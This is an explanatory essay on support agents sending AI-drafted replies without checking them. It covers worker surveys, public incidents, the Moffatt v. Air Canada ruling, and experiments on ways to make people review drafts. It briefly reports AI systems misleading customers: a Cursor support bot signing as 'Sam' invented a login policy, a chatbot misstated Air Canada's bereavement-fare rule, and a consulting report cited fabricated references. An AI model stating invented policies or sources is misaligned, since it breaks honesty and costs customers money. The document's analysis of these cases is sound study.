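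Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that complacent staff will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Support agents who send AI-drafted replies unchecked raise the same concern, but Crosman gives no count of how often such mistakes are missed.

### What call-centre workers say

Researchers have surveyed support staff less often, and mostly about stress and workload. In 2023 the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an American union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members together with Cornell and McMaster universities. Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, described the results to the US Senate in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. The main concern was software that monitors calls, prompts the agent and reports to managers whether the agent sticks to the script. Agents told the union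 that these prompts often recommend wrong solutions that may break company policy, and that they can be disciplined for following them.

Salaam gives no percentage for that complaint, and the union bargains with employers over these tools. However, the survey also found that tools for looking up product and customer information improved job satisfaction. CWA repeats this finding in its summary, although it doesn't help the case against AI, so the survey probably didn't just collect grievances.

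A Korean union federation's research institute surveyed 168 call-centre workers in autumn 2025. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that 63.1% had dealt with customer complaints about AI systems, and that complaints rose from 8.55 a day before AI to 10.08 after it. The workers presumably estimated the earlier figure from memory. The complaints could be about voice bots that customers had to get past before reaching a person, so they are weak evidence about AI-drafted replies.

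The closest evidence on checking comes from a Chinese electricity company. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 workers who answer its phones. The assistant transcribes the call, enters the customer's address in a form, and uses the address to pick the local power unit that will get the job. A team leader said that if staff accept the default without verifying it, "there will be many errors". The team leader also found that trimming the assistant's wordy call summaries could take longer than typing a short one.

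So these workers know that the output needs checking, and they say they check it. But three of the paper's authors work for Guangxi Power Grid, apparently the interviewees' employer, and the interviews took place at work. An employee who routinely accepted the default had good reason not to mention it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that being observed may have affected people's behaviour, and they had no logs to compare with the interviews.

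Agents may not feel that they depend much on AI. In the 2026 *Agent Survey Report* from UJET, which sells call-centre software, none of the agents called AI critical to their daily success and only 8% thought they would struggle without it. This is some evidence against heavy reliance, although agents who don't need AI drafts can still send them unread.

None of these studies measured whether agents check less when they are busy. The closest evidence is the survey that Ni and colleagues report, in which two thirds of Alibaba's agents said they tend to follow the assistant's suggestions at peak hours, but that question didn't cover whether they checked the suggestions.

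### Messages with the instructions left in

Text that no attentive person would have sent is the most convincing public sign that an agent didn't read a message before sending it. A Cathay Pacific passenger booked from Hong Kong to Okinawa used the airline's chat to deal with a flight cancelled during Typhoon Jangmi, and received writing instructions instead of an answer. The instructions, which began "Hi, co-pilot", were to use a positive tone and "I" statements and to acknowledge the customer's feelings.

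View from the Wing's *Airlines Are Using AI To Manufacture Empathy Instead Of Solving Problems* argues that a human agent meant to give these instructions to a drafting tool but pasted them into the customer's chat. The blogger, Gary Leff, points out that the text addresses a writing assistant by name, and that Cathay has promoted Microsoft Copilot to its staff. This is the most likely explanation, but Leff inferred it, and the article includes no statement from the airline. Many readers instead thought a chatbot had leaked its own instructions.

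If Leff is right, this is a case of a person sending AI-related text unread during a rush. The timing is weak evidence that the rush made agents less careful, because airlines send far more messages during a typhoon and would make more mistakes of every kind even if agents were as careful as usual. Anyone who glanced at the message would have caught this mistake, whereas the mistake in the kettle draft doesn't show in its text.

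Leftover instructions in an email may come from a badly set-up template rather than a careless sender. GOOD describes a job rejection that contained a request to write something "warm but generic". The request followed an unfilled placeholder for the rejection message, which suggests that software filled in a template and mailed it, perhaps without anyone seeing the individual email.

The best-documented case of people delivering faulty AI text comes from consulting. Deloitte gave the Australian government a report worth about US$290,000 that contained invented references, and later agreed to refund part of the fee. Fortune (2025) reports that an academic named Rudge noticed that the report credited a Sydney law professor with a nonexistent book on a subject outside the professor's field. Rudge had never heard of the book and knew immediately that something was wrong. Deloitte's consultants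 weren't working through a live chat queue, so that kind of time pressure can't be the whole explanation for unchecked text. The error came to light because an expert happened to read the page, and a customer asking about a store's marketplace policy is unlikely to know enough to notice a similar mistake.

### A human name is not enough

In some well-known cases, no human sent the reply. When users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, were unexpectedly logged out, they wrote to customer support and received a reply from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. No such policy existed. Fortune reports that an AI system had written and sent the email, and that a co-founder apologised for the incorrect response. The chatbot in the Air Canada case, which led to a much-cited legal ruling, also answered customers by itself.

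Complaints about Verizon's live chat in June 2026 are harder to classify. Sohail (2026) presents them as the work of a chatbot, relying mainly on one Reddit post. A customer had asked why the internet connection was so poor on one block and was told that an old service address was the cause. When the customer objected that a visiting service worker had the same trouble there, the reply called this "an excellent catch" and agreed that the address couldn't affect somebody else's device.

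The customer wrote that "the rep" had given the explanation about the address. Sohail calls the same party a representative in one sentence and a chatbot in the next. The reply does sound like a language model, but it could have come from an autonomous system, a human agent using a drafting assistant, or an agent who has picked up the style. The post doesn't include enough information to tell which. In a separate complaint from 2026, described by PhoneArena, Verizon had cut off a customer's phone over disputed charges. Chat was then the only way to get help, and the customer reportedly reached bots there. In that case, software appears to have been answering alone. Neither complaint is a documented case of an agent sending an unchecked draft.

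### Why so few cases come to light

A false reply under a human name looks like an ordinary human mistake. The kettle customer would conclude that the agent was careless or badly trained, and would have no reason to suspect a drafting assistant. The chat transcript shows what the agent sent but not where the words came from. Alibaba's records show when an agent used a suggestion, but customers don't see such records. A company that investigates the complaint may well record it as agent error, which is accurate but leaves out the assistant's role.

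Leff notes that airlines' human agents give out wrong information all the time, and that customers can rarely get the call recordings. Written chats are easier to save, but the sums at stake are usually too small for anyone to pursue.

Suppose, as a guess, that one customer in ten who gets a false reply finds out that it was false, one in fifty of those suspects AI, and one in a hundred of those posts a screenshot. Then 50,000 false replies would produce one public case. When a reply contains leftover instructions, the customer sees at once that something is wrong and that AI was involved. That is probably why most public cases are embarrassing slips and hardly any involve wrong refund rules. The short list of incidents therefore doesn't show whether unchecked drafts are rare or common.

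### The company's responsibility to the customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. *Human vs. Machine*, a university teaching case, recounts that the airline's chatbot said a passenger could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy ruled out applications after the trip, and Moffatt never received the discount.

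In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. This means, roughly, that the airline failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of what it told a customer, and that the customer reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

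The Air Canada ruling applied an ordinary rule about misleading customers, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, which came from a small-claims tribunal. American Banker's *AI use in customer service faces legal challenges that could hit banks* therefore goes too far in taking the case to call into question any use of generative AI with customers by a company such as a bank.

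The kettle case is almost the same as Air Canada's if the customer relies on the promised refund and misses the 48-hour limit. If a human agent sent the message, the company's position is no better than the airline's, and in some ways it is worse. Employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work, so the company couldn't even try to argue that somebody else was speaking. It also had a person in place to catch the mistake.

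Barclay Damon, an American law firm, expects courts to ask whether relying on AI output was reasonable, given how important the decision was, whether anyone could have verified the output, and how foreseeable the error was. In the kettle case, the agent could have found the correct information in about forty seconds. The error was also foreseeable, because vendors warn that drafts can be wrong and tell agents to review them. A company could reply that it had told its agents to check every draft, but that defence would seem weak if its handling-time target left no time for checking. The instruction would then mainly show that the company knew about the risk.

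An employer may hold an agent responsible for a mistake that the employer's own software suggested. Salaam describes union members whose software reported them if they departed from the script, but whose managers could discipline them if following it breached policy. A company that blames the agent still has to compensate the customer.

### Rules that depend on someone reading

Some laws about AI relax other duties when a person has reviewed the output. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer saying so and instructions for reaching a person. A message is exempt if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it.

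The exemption therefore doesn't apply when a physician sends a draft unread, and the message should carry the disclaimer. Without it, the patient gets neither the review nor the warning. An automatic notice like the one in the San Diego trial wouldn't make the exemption apply, because it depends on what the provider did. The reading-time test could sometimes reveal a breach.

The exemption still sets a low bar. The law doesn't define "reviewed", so a provider who reads a draft carefully without opening the patient's record might well qualify. But reading a draft isn't enough to protect the patient. Many of the physicians who missed planted errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, including some who sent the drafts unedited, had presumably read them. The law also applies only to health care, so it doesn't cover support agents in other industries.

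Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III.

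The date makes no difference for most support desks, because ordinary customer service isn't on that list. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, decide who is eligible for public benefits, set prices for life and health insurance, or sort emergency calls. An assistant that helps a bank's agent explain a card fee isn't on the list, but it would be a high-risk system if it also assessed whether the customer should get a loan.

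Another part of the Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. If a chatbot promised the kettle refund, the customer would need to be able to tell that it was a machine. A drafting assistant deals with the agent instead, so on the plainest reading the customer is dealing with a person, even if that person sends every draft unread.

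## Trials of ways to get drafts checked

The simplest way to get agents to check drafts is to tell them to, as vendors already do. A company can also train its agents, change what they have to do before sending a draft, give them better reasons to check, redesign the draft, or lighten the workload. Researchers have tested versions of most of these ideas, but *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most of the tests involve decisions with a right and a wrong choice rather than writing. Hardly any of the tests involve a waiting customer, so a remedy that worked in an experiment may be too slow for a busy support desk.

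### Twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

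About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the group given flawed recommendations did as well as the other group on the three cases where its recommendations were sound, it must have scored more than 20 points lower on the rest.

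All the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. But the AI's errors misled these physicians even though they were trained, had about twelve minutes per case and didn't have to use the AI. A course is unlikely to be enough for agents who have a few seconds per draft.

People may also fail to notice when an AI system has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked on a case with a chatbot. Their diagnoses became more accurate, but they couldn't reliably tell whether the AI had helped or done harm.

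Training takes no time during a rush, which is a real advantage. It doesn't make the kettle draft any quicker to check, though.

### Deciding before the draft appears

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

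Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds while the software supposedly processed the image, or make their own choice first. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the three designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

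There was no measurable difference between the three designs. A click is more practical than a 30-second wait, because it takes a second, while the wait is longer than the 24 seconds that Taobao's agents have for an average message. However, the groups were small, and a click could prove less effective in a larger experiment.

The best evidence for a busy desk comes from Swaroop and colleagues, who tested one of these designs under time pressure. In their second experiment, some participants had to prescribe a medicine before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer:

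| | Poor recommendations accepted | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|
| No timers, AI first | 41% | 76 |
| No timers, own answer first | 36% | 79 |
| Timers, AI first | 59% | 41 |
| Timers, own answer first | 44% | 55 |

Answering first made a clear difference only when people were in a hurry. It also added 14 seconds per alien patient, so people could treat about 22 in twenty minutes instead of 29. Their average score per patient was about the same either way, because the AI's recommendations were usually good. A manager who saw only those averages would turn the feature off as soon as the team got busy.

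Physicians also seem to defer more to an AI system if they see its recommendation before forming their own judgement, according to research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The effect was particularly strong when the system explained its recommendation.

A support agent could make the decision first and leave the writing to the assistant. Having the agent write the whole reply first would make the draft pointless. For the kettle, the agent might choose between "store refund", "claim against seller" and "replacement", and the assistant would write the message for that option. None of these experiments tested this. It might work better than a delay when agents are rushed, since they would have to choose before they got any text, although a hurried agent could click the first option every time.

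### Asking for a reason

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students on a data science course eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or a data source unrelated to the proposal. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 of them also had to give a brief written reason.

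Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and the other students accepted 65%. Those who gave reasons were no less likely to accept the sound suggestions. This is better than a general increase in suspicion, which would have led them to reject sound suggestions too.

Many of the reasons were poor. Students often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a phrase such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Perhaps having to write anything at all slowed them down enough to notice problems.

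Having to give reasons slowed the students down. Among those who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. An agent could spend that long once in a chat, for a refund, but not on every message. Each student also gave reasons only eight times, and an agent who has to justify forty refunds a day will probably be reusing a stock phrase by the end of the week.

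More elaborate questions don't necessarily work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written texts, such as an analysis of product reviews, along with the AI's plan for producing them. Three of the five plans contained an error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed, a third had to do both, and a fourth only had to click "Proceed".

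None of the questions reliably beat "Proceed". Participants asked to look for assumptions missed fewer errors than those asked the what-if question, but the difference between the assumptions group and the "Proceed" group could have been chance. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question appeared to make people's feedback less accurate than it was with no question. Because these results conflict, a company has little reason to use either question.

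Looking for assumptions might still suit the kettle draft, which assumes that the store sold the kettle. An agent who is asked "Who sold this item?" has to look at the order, but one who is asked "What has the AI assumed?" first has to realise that the seller matters.

### Rejecting a draft without rewriting it

All of these remedies make it harder to accept bad advice. Rejecting an AI draft is also hard, because the agent then has to write another reply.

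Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to type in the right number for any figure they marked as incorrect.

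Participants who had to supply the right number let more wrong figures through, but they also flagged fewer figures that were right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results, at 68% compared with 66%, and no different after statistical adjustment. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work by under-reporting errors as weak.

Equal accuracy isn't good enough for refunds, because an agent who wrongly rejects a good draft loses perhaps a minute, while one who accepts the kettle draft may cost the customer $42. A company should therefore make rejecting a draft as easy as accepting it, for example with a "Wrong policy" button that asks the assistant for a new draft. Agents would probably reject more good drafts too, but that is acceptable for drafts about refunds.

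Participants in the experiment corrected 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31% when they had to apply the definitions to spot the error, even though the definitions were at the bottom of the same screen. The kettle mistake is also about which rule applies.

Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. A support desk can hardly hire only sceptics, but it might choose its more sceptical agents to audit a sample of replies.

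### Accountability, bonuses and planted errors

After their flight experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people take more care when they have to answer for their work. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So it matters whether a company holds its agents accountable for false promises or only for handling time.

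Bonuses have worked less well. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. This made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was small and most people couldn't win it. When Shaw and Nave combined payment for correct answers with immediate feedback, people rejected more of the AI's wrong answers but still followed many.

Support agents rarely find out right away that a reply they sent made a false promise. Airport screeners have a similar problem because they rarely see a real weapon, so software occasionally adds an image of one to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then shows them whether they caught it. In laboratory searches, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several remedies that failed before finding that people missed fewer rare targets after short periods with many targets and full feedback (*Low target prevalence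 is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, 2007).

A drafting assistant could do the same with false promises. It would occasionally put one in a draft deliberately. If the agent clicked "send", the software would block the message, point out the error and supply a correct draft. The customer would wait a few seconds longer for the reply.

The evidence for using planted errors at a support desk is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for treating sepsis, recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice, but this is a recommendation rather than a trial. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that a single session wouldn't be enough. Making the first three figures all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. Agents might also resent the planted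 errors as traps, or learn to recognise them if they look artificial.

Even if planted errors taught agents nothing, the company could use them to test whether agents check less when they are busy. It would control how many drafts were wrong, so it wouldn't mistake a rise in bad drafts for a drop in checking. Suppose it plants two errors a week for each of 100 agents, half in busy hours and half in quiet ones. After four weeks, it would have 400 results from each, enough to detect the difference if agents catch 70% of the errors in quiet hours and 60% in busy ones.

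### Showing doubt

An agent who knew which drafts were doubtful could check those and send the rest. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" whenever the simulated AI was unsure. The message made no measurable difference compared with an explanation alone.

The way a model words its doubt may affect how readily people accept its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

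Showing people other models' ratings of an AI's output has also helped. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

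The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy. But a coloured light is one of the few remedies that a busy agent can use almost instantly, at least when it is green. However, the light could be green when the draft is wrong. If the three models are given only the kettle draft and the store's refund article, all three may approve the draft, because they have no information about who sold the kettle. Their agreement might even reassure an agent who would otherwise have checked.

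Highlighting parts of the text also requires choosing the right signal. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested two kinds of highlighting on AI-written code with 30 programmers. They worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the words programmers were most likely to change, but highlighting words to which the model had given a low probability didn't help. In the kettle draft, "within five days" comes from a real policy, so the model would probably give it a fairly high probability. It would be safer to highlight every amount, deadline and promise that the software can't match to the customer's record.

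### When explanations increase reliance

It seems obvious that an assistant should explain its drafts. In practice, explanations can make people trust wrong advice.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied 200 people who estimated prices with an AI system's help. Some saw which features of each item had influenced the AI's estimate. Seeing these features was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. But it also led them to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more such cases. The researchers varied only the explanations, not the attitudes, so the link between attitudes and errors is less certain than an experimental result. That link fits Skitka's finding that students who felt relieved of responsibility made more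 errors.

The form of the explanation matters too. In a radiology study by Spitzer and colleagues, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

A plausible way to reconcile these results is that explanations help when they make an error easier to find. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise summarises earlier research as showing that easily digested explanations reduce over-reliance. If the kettle draft comes with "Based on the refund policy", the agent learns nothing useful and may feel reassured. A better note would quote the condition next to the fact that decides it:

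> **Rule used:** refunds within five days for items sold by the store
> **This item:** sold by an independent seller

An agent can spot that contradiction in a couple of seconds. The note shortens the check, so by the checking formula more checks are worthwhile, even during a rush.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies usually build drafting assistants on general-purpose models, whose developers publish guidelines for how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. Its guidance on reliance mainly covers emotional dependence on a model, which is a different problem from sending drafts unchecked.

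The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to express exactly as much confidence as they have. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. By that standard, a support agent would presumably endorse relying on an assistant for polite wording, but not for an unchecked refund decision.

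These guidelines are mostly about what a model tells its user, but a drafting assistant has two readers, the agent and the customer. If it puts its doubts in the draft, the agent may send them to the customer, and if it leaves them out, the agent may never learn of them. The software needs a separate place for notes to the agent. Guidelines also can't make a model doubt something it has no reason to question. The assistant that wrote the kettle draft had a clear rule and no sign that another applied.

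### Leaving part of the reply unwritten

The assistant can leave a doubtful fact out of the draft instead of warning the agent about it. A draft might read "You'll have your money back within [check who sold the item]", and the software could refuse to send it until the agent filled the gap. An agent can't overlook the gap as they might a warning, but a hurried agent can still fill it with a guess. The information needed to fill the gap should therefore appear next to it.

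The assistant could also ask the agent a question before drafting, such as which of two orders the customer means. This takes a few seconds, and some assistants could look up the answer instead. Asking makes most sense when only the agent or the customer knows the answer.

For some questions, it may be better to show the agent no draft. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants without AI did much better than the others on meals where the AI was wrong. Over all the meals, however, they found the best replacement only 17% of the time, about half as often as participants with AI. So withholding all drafts would be a mistake, and the assistant has to predict which ones are likely to be bad. Swaroop and colleagues cite two studies in which selective advice worked. In one, Noti and Chen trained a program to show an AI system's predictions of reoffending only when the AI was more likely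 than the person to be right, and people's overall performance improved.

A desk could use its own history in the same way. If agents keep correcting drafts about marketplace refunds, the desk could stop offering those drafts until someone fixes the search. It would also need an audit to find errors, because agents can't correct the ones they don't notice.

### Fewer chats and fuller checks

A limit on the number of open chats would reduce the competing tasks that made people complacent in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment. But none of these studies tested such a limit at a support desk with AI drafts, and agents would have to finish chats faster to serve as many customers. Taobao's agents had an average of 2.68 chats open. With a limit of two, they would have to shorten the average chat from 466 seconds to roughly 350. Some of that would happen naturally, because agents spent 181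 of the 466 seconds busy in other chats, but about two thirds of those 181 seconds would have to disappear or the queue would grow. The limit would be hardest to keep during busy hours, when agents have the most competing tasks.

Full checks add much less time overall if agents make them only for risky topics. A forty-second check in every chat would lengthen the average Taobao chat by about 9%. If only one chat in five involved a refund, a fee or a deadline, checking just those chats would lengthen the average by less than 2%. The company has to choose the risky topics in advance, because agents who make that choice during a rush will be tempted to skip every check.

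Support teams could move some risky promises from live chat to a later email, which gives someone time to check them. A store, for example, could tell a customer that it will confirm a refund by email within the hour. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested AI-drafted letters that similarly confirm the advice a client has received. Advisers produced more than 500 in two pilots. According to the Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. These figures depend on the advisers having noticed any errors.

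Software can do part of the checking without taking any of the agent's time. In Im's simulated episodes, a simple rule caught forbidden changes better than an AI judge did. A comparable rule for the store would block any draft that promises a store refund on an item from an independent seller. It would work the same way however many customers are waiting. But somebody has to write a rule for each policy and update it when the policy changes. The software also has to recognise a promise in ordinary prose, and if it raises too many false alarms, agents will learn to click past them.

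### Caddy and the second reviewer

Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with problems such as debt, benefits and housing, has a second person review every AI answer. Advisers who need help with a client's question can ask Caddy, an assistant that the charity developed with a government AI team. SCVO's *Building Caddy an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025) explains that Caddy drafts a response from trusted sources such as the government's website. A supervisor reviews the response before the adviser sees it. The client always deals with a human adviser. Stanford Law School describes a four-to-six-week pilot in six local offices.

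UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that 80% of Caddy's responses in early trials were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. A British government page, *Frontline services*, reports that Caddy halved response times in a randomised controlled trial. So a desk can apparently add a second reviewer and still save time, at least where agents used to spend a long time finding answers. Neither figure measures how many errors the supervisors missed, because the 80% could include wrong answers that they approved.

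A second reviewer helps less if both people miss the same errors. Suppose an agent and a supervisor each miss two thirds of wrong drafts, like the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation. If their misses are unrelated, 44% of wrong drafts get past both. If noticing an error requires checking an order record that neither of them opens, the second review adds almost nothing. Working in pairs didn't help the students in Skitka's follow-up flight experiment either.

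A support desk also has far more messages to review. If twenty agents each finished 20 chats an hour, and each chat included one important promise to check, supervisors would receive 400 drafts an hour. At forty seconds each, checking them would take four or five supervisors working full time. During a rush, drafts would pile up and the supervisors would have the same reasons to hurry as the agents. A shop could still have a second person review large refunds or unusual exceptions.

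### The kettle refund, redesigned

For the kettle, the most promising combination is to have the agent decide first, put the deciding facts beside the choice, and let software check the result. When the customer writes about the cracked lid, the assistant would not draft a refund straight away. It would first show the agent a short panel:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Sold by** | Independent seller |
| **Delivered** | Yesterday, 3 p.m. |
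| **Photo of damage** | None yet |
| **Choose** | Store refund / Claim against seller / Replacement |

The agent no longer has to open four screens. If they choose "Store refund" out of habit, the automatic rule compares the choice with the seller and stops it. If they choose "Claim against seller", the assistant drafts this:

> I'm so sorry your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. An independent seller sold it, so the seller has to review your claim. Please upload a photo of the damage by 3 p.m. tomorrow. The seller then has seven days to accept or contest the claim. If they accept it, you'll get your $42 back.

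An average reader needs about 14 seconds to read this. If we guess that the panel takes another ten seconds, the whole step takes about 24 seconds, roughly the time a Taobao agent has for an average message. If the agent sends the draft unread, the customer still gets the right deadline and no false promise, as long as the order record is correct.

The design would fail if the record named the wrong seller, or if the store changed its marketplace policy and nobody updated the rule. It also wouldn't help with a problem nobody had anticipated, such as a seller who has gone out of business. In those cases, the store still depends on an agent noticing something odd and having time to look into it. The store could test this by occasionally planting drafts with the wrong deadline and comparing how many the agents catch on a quiet Tuesday and in the week before Christmas.
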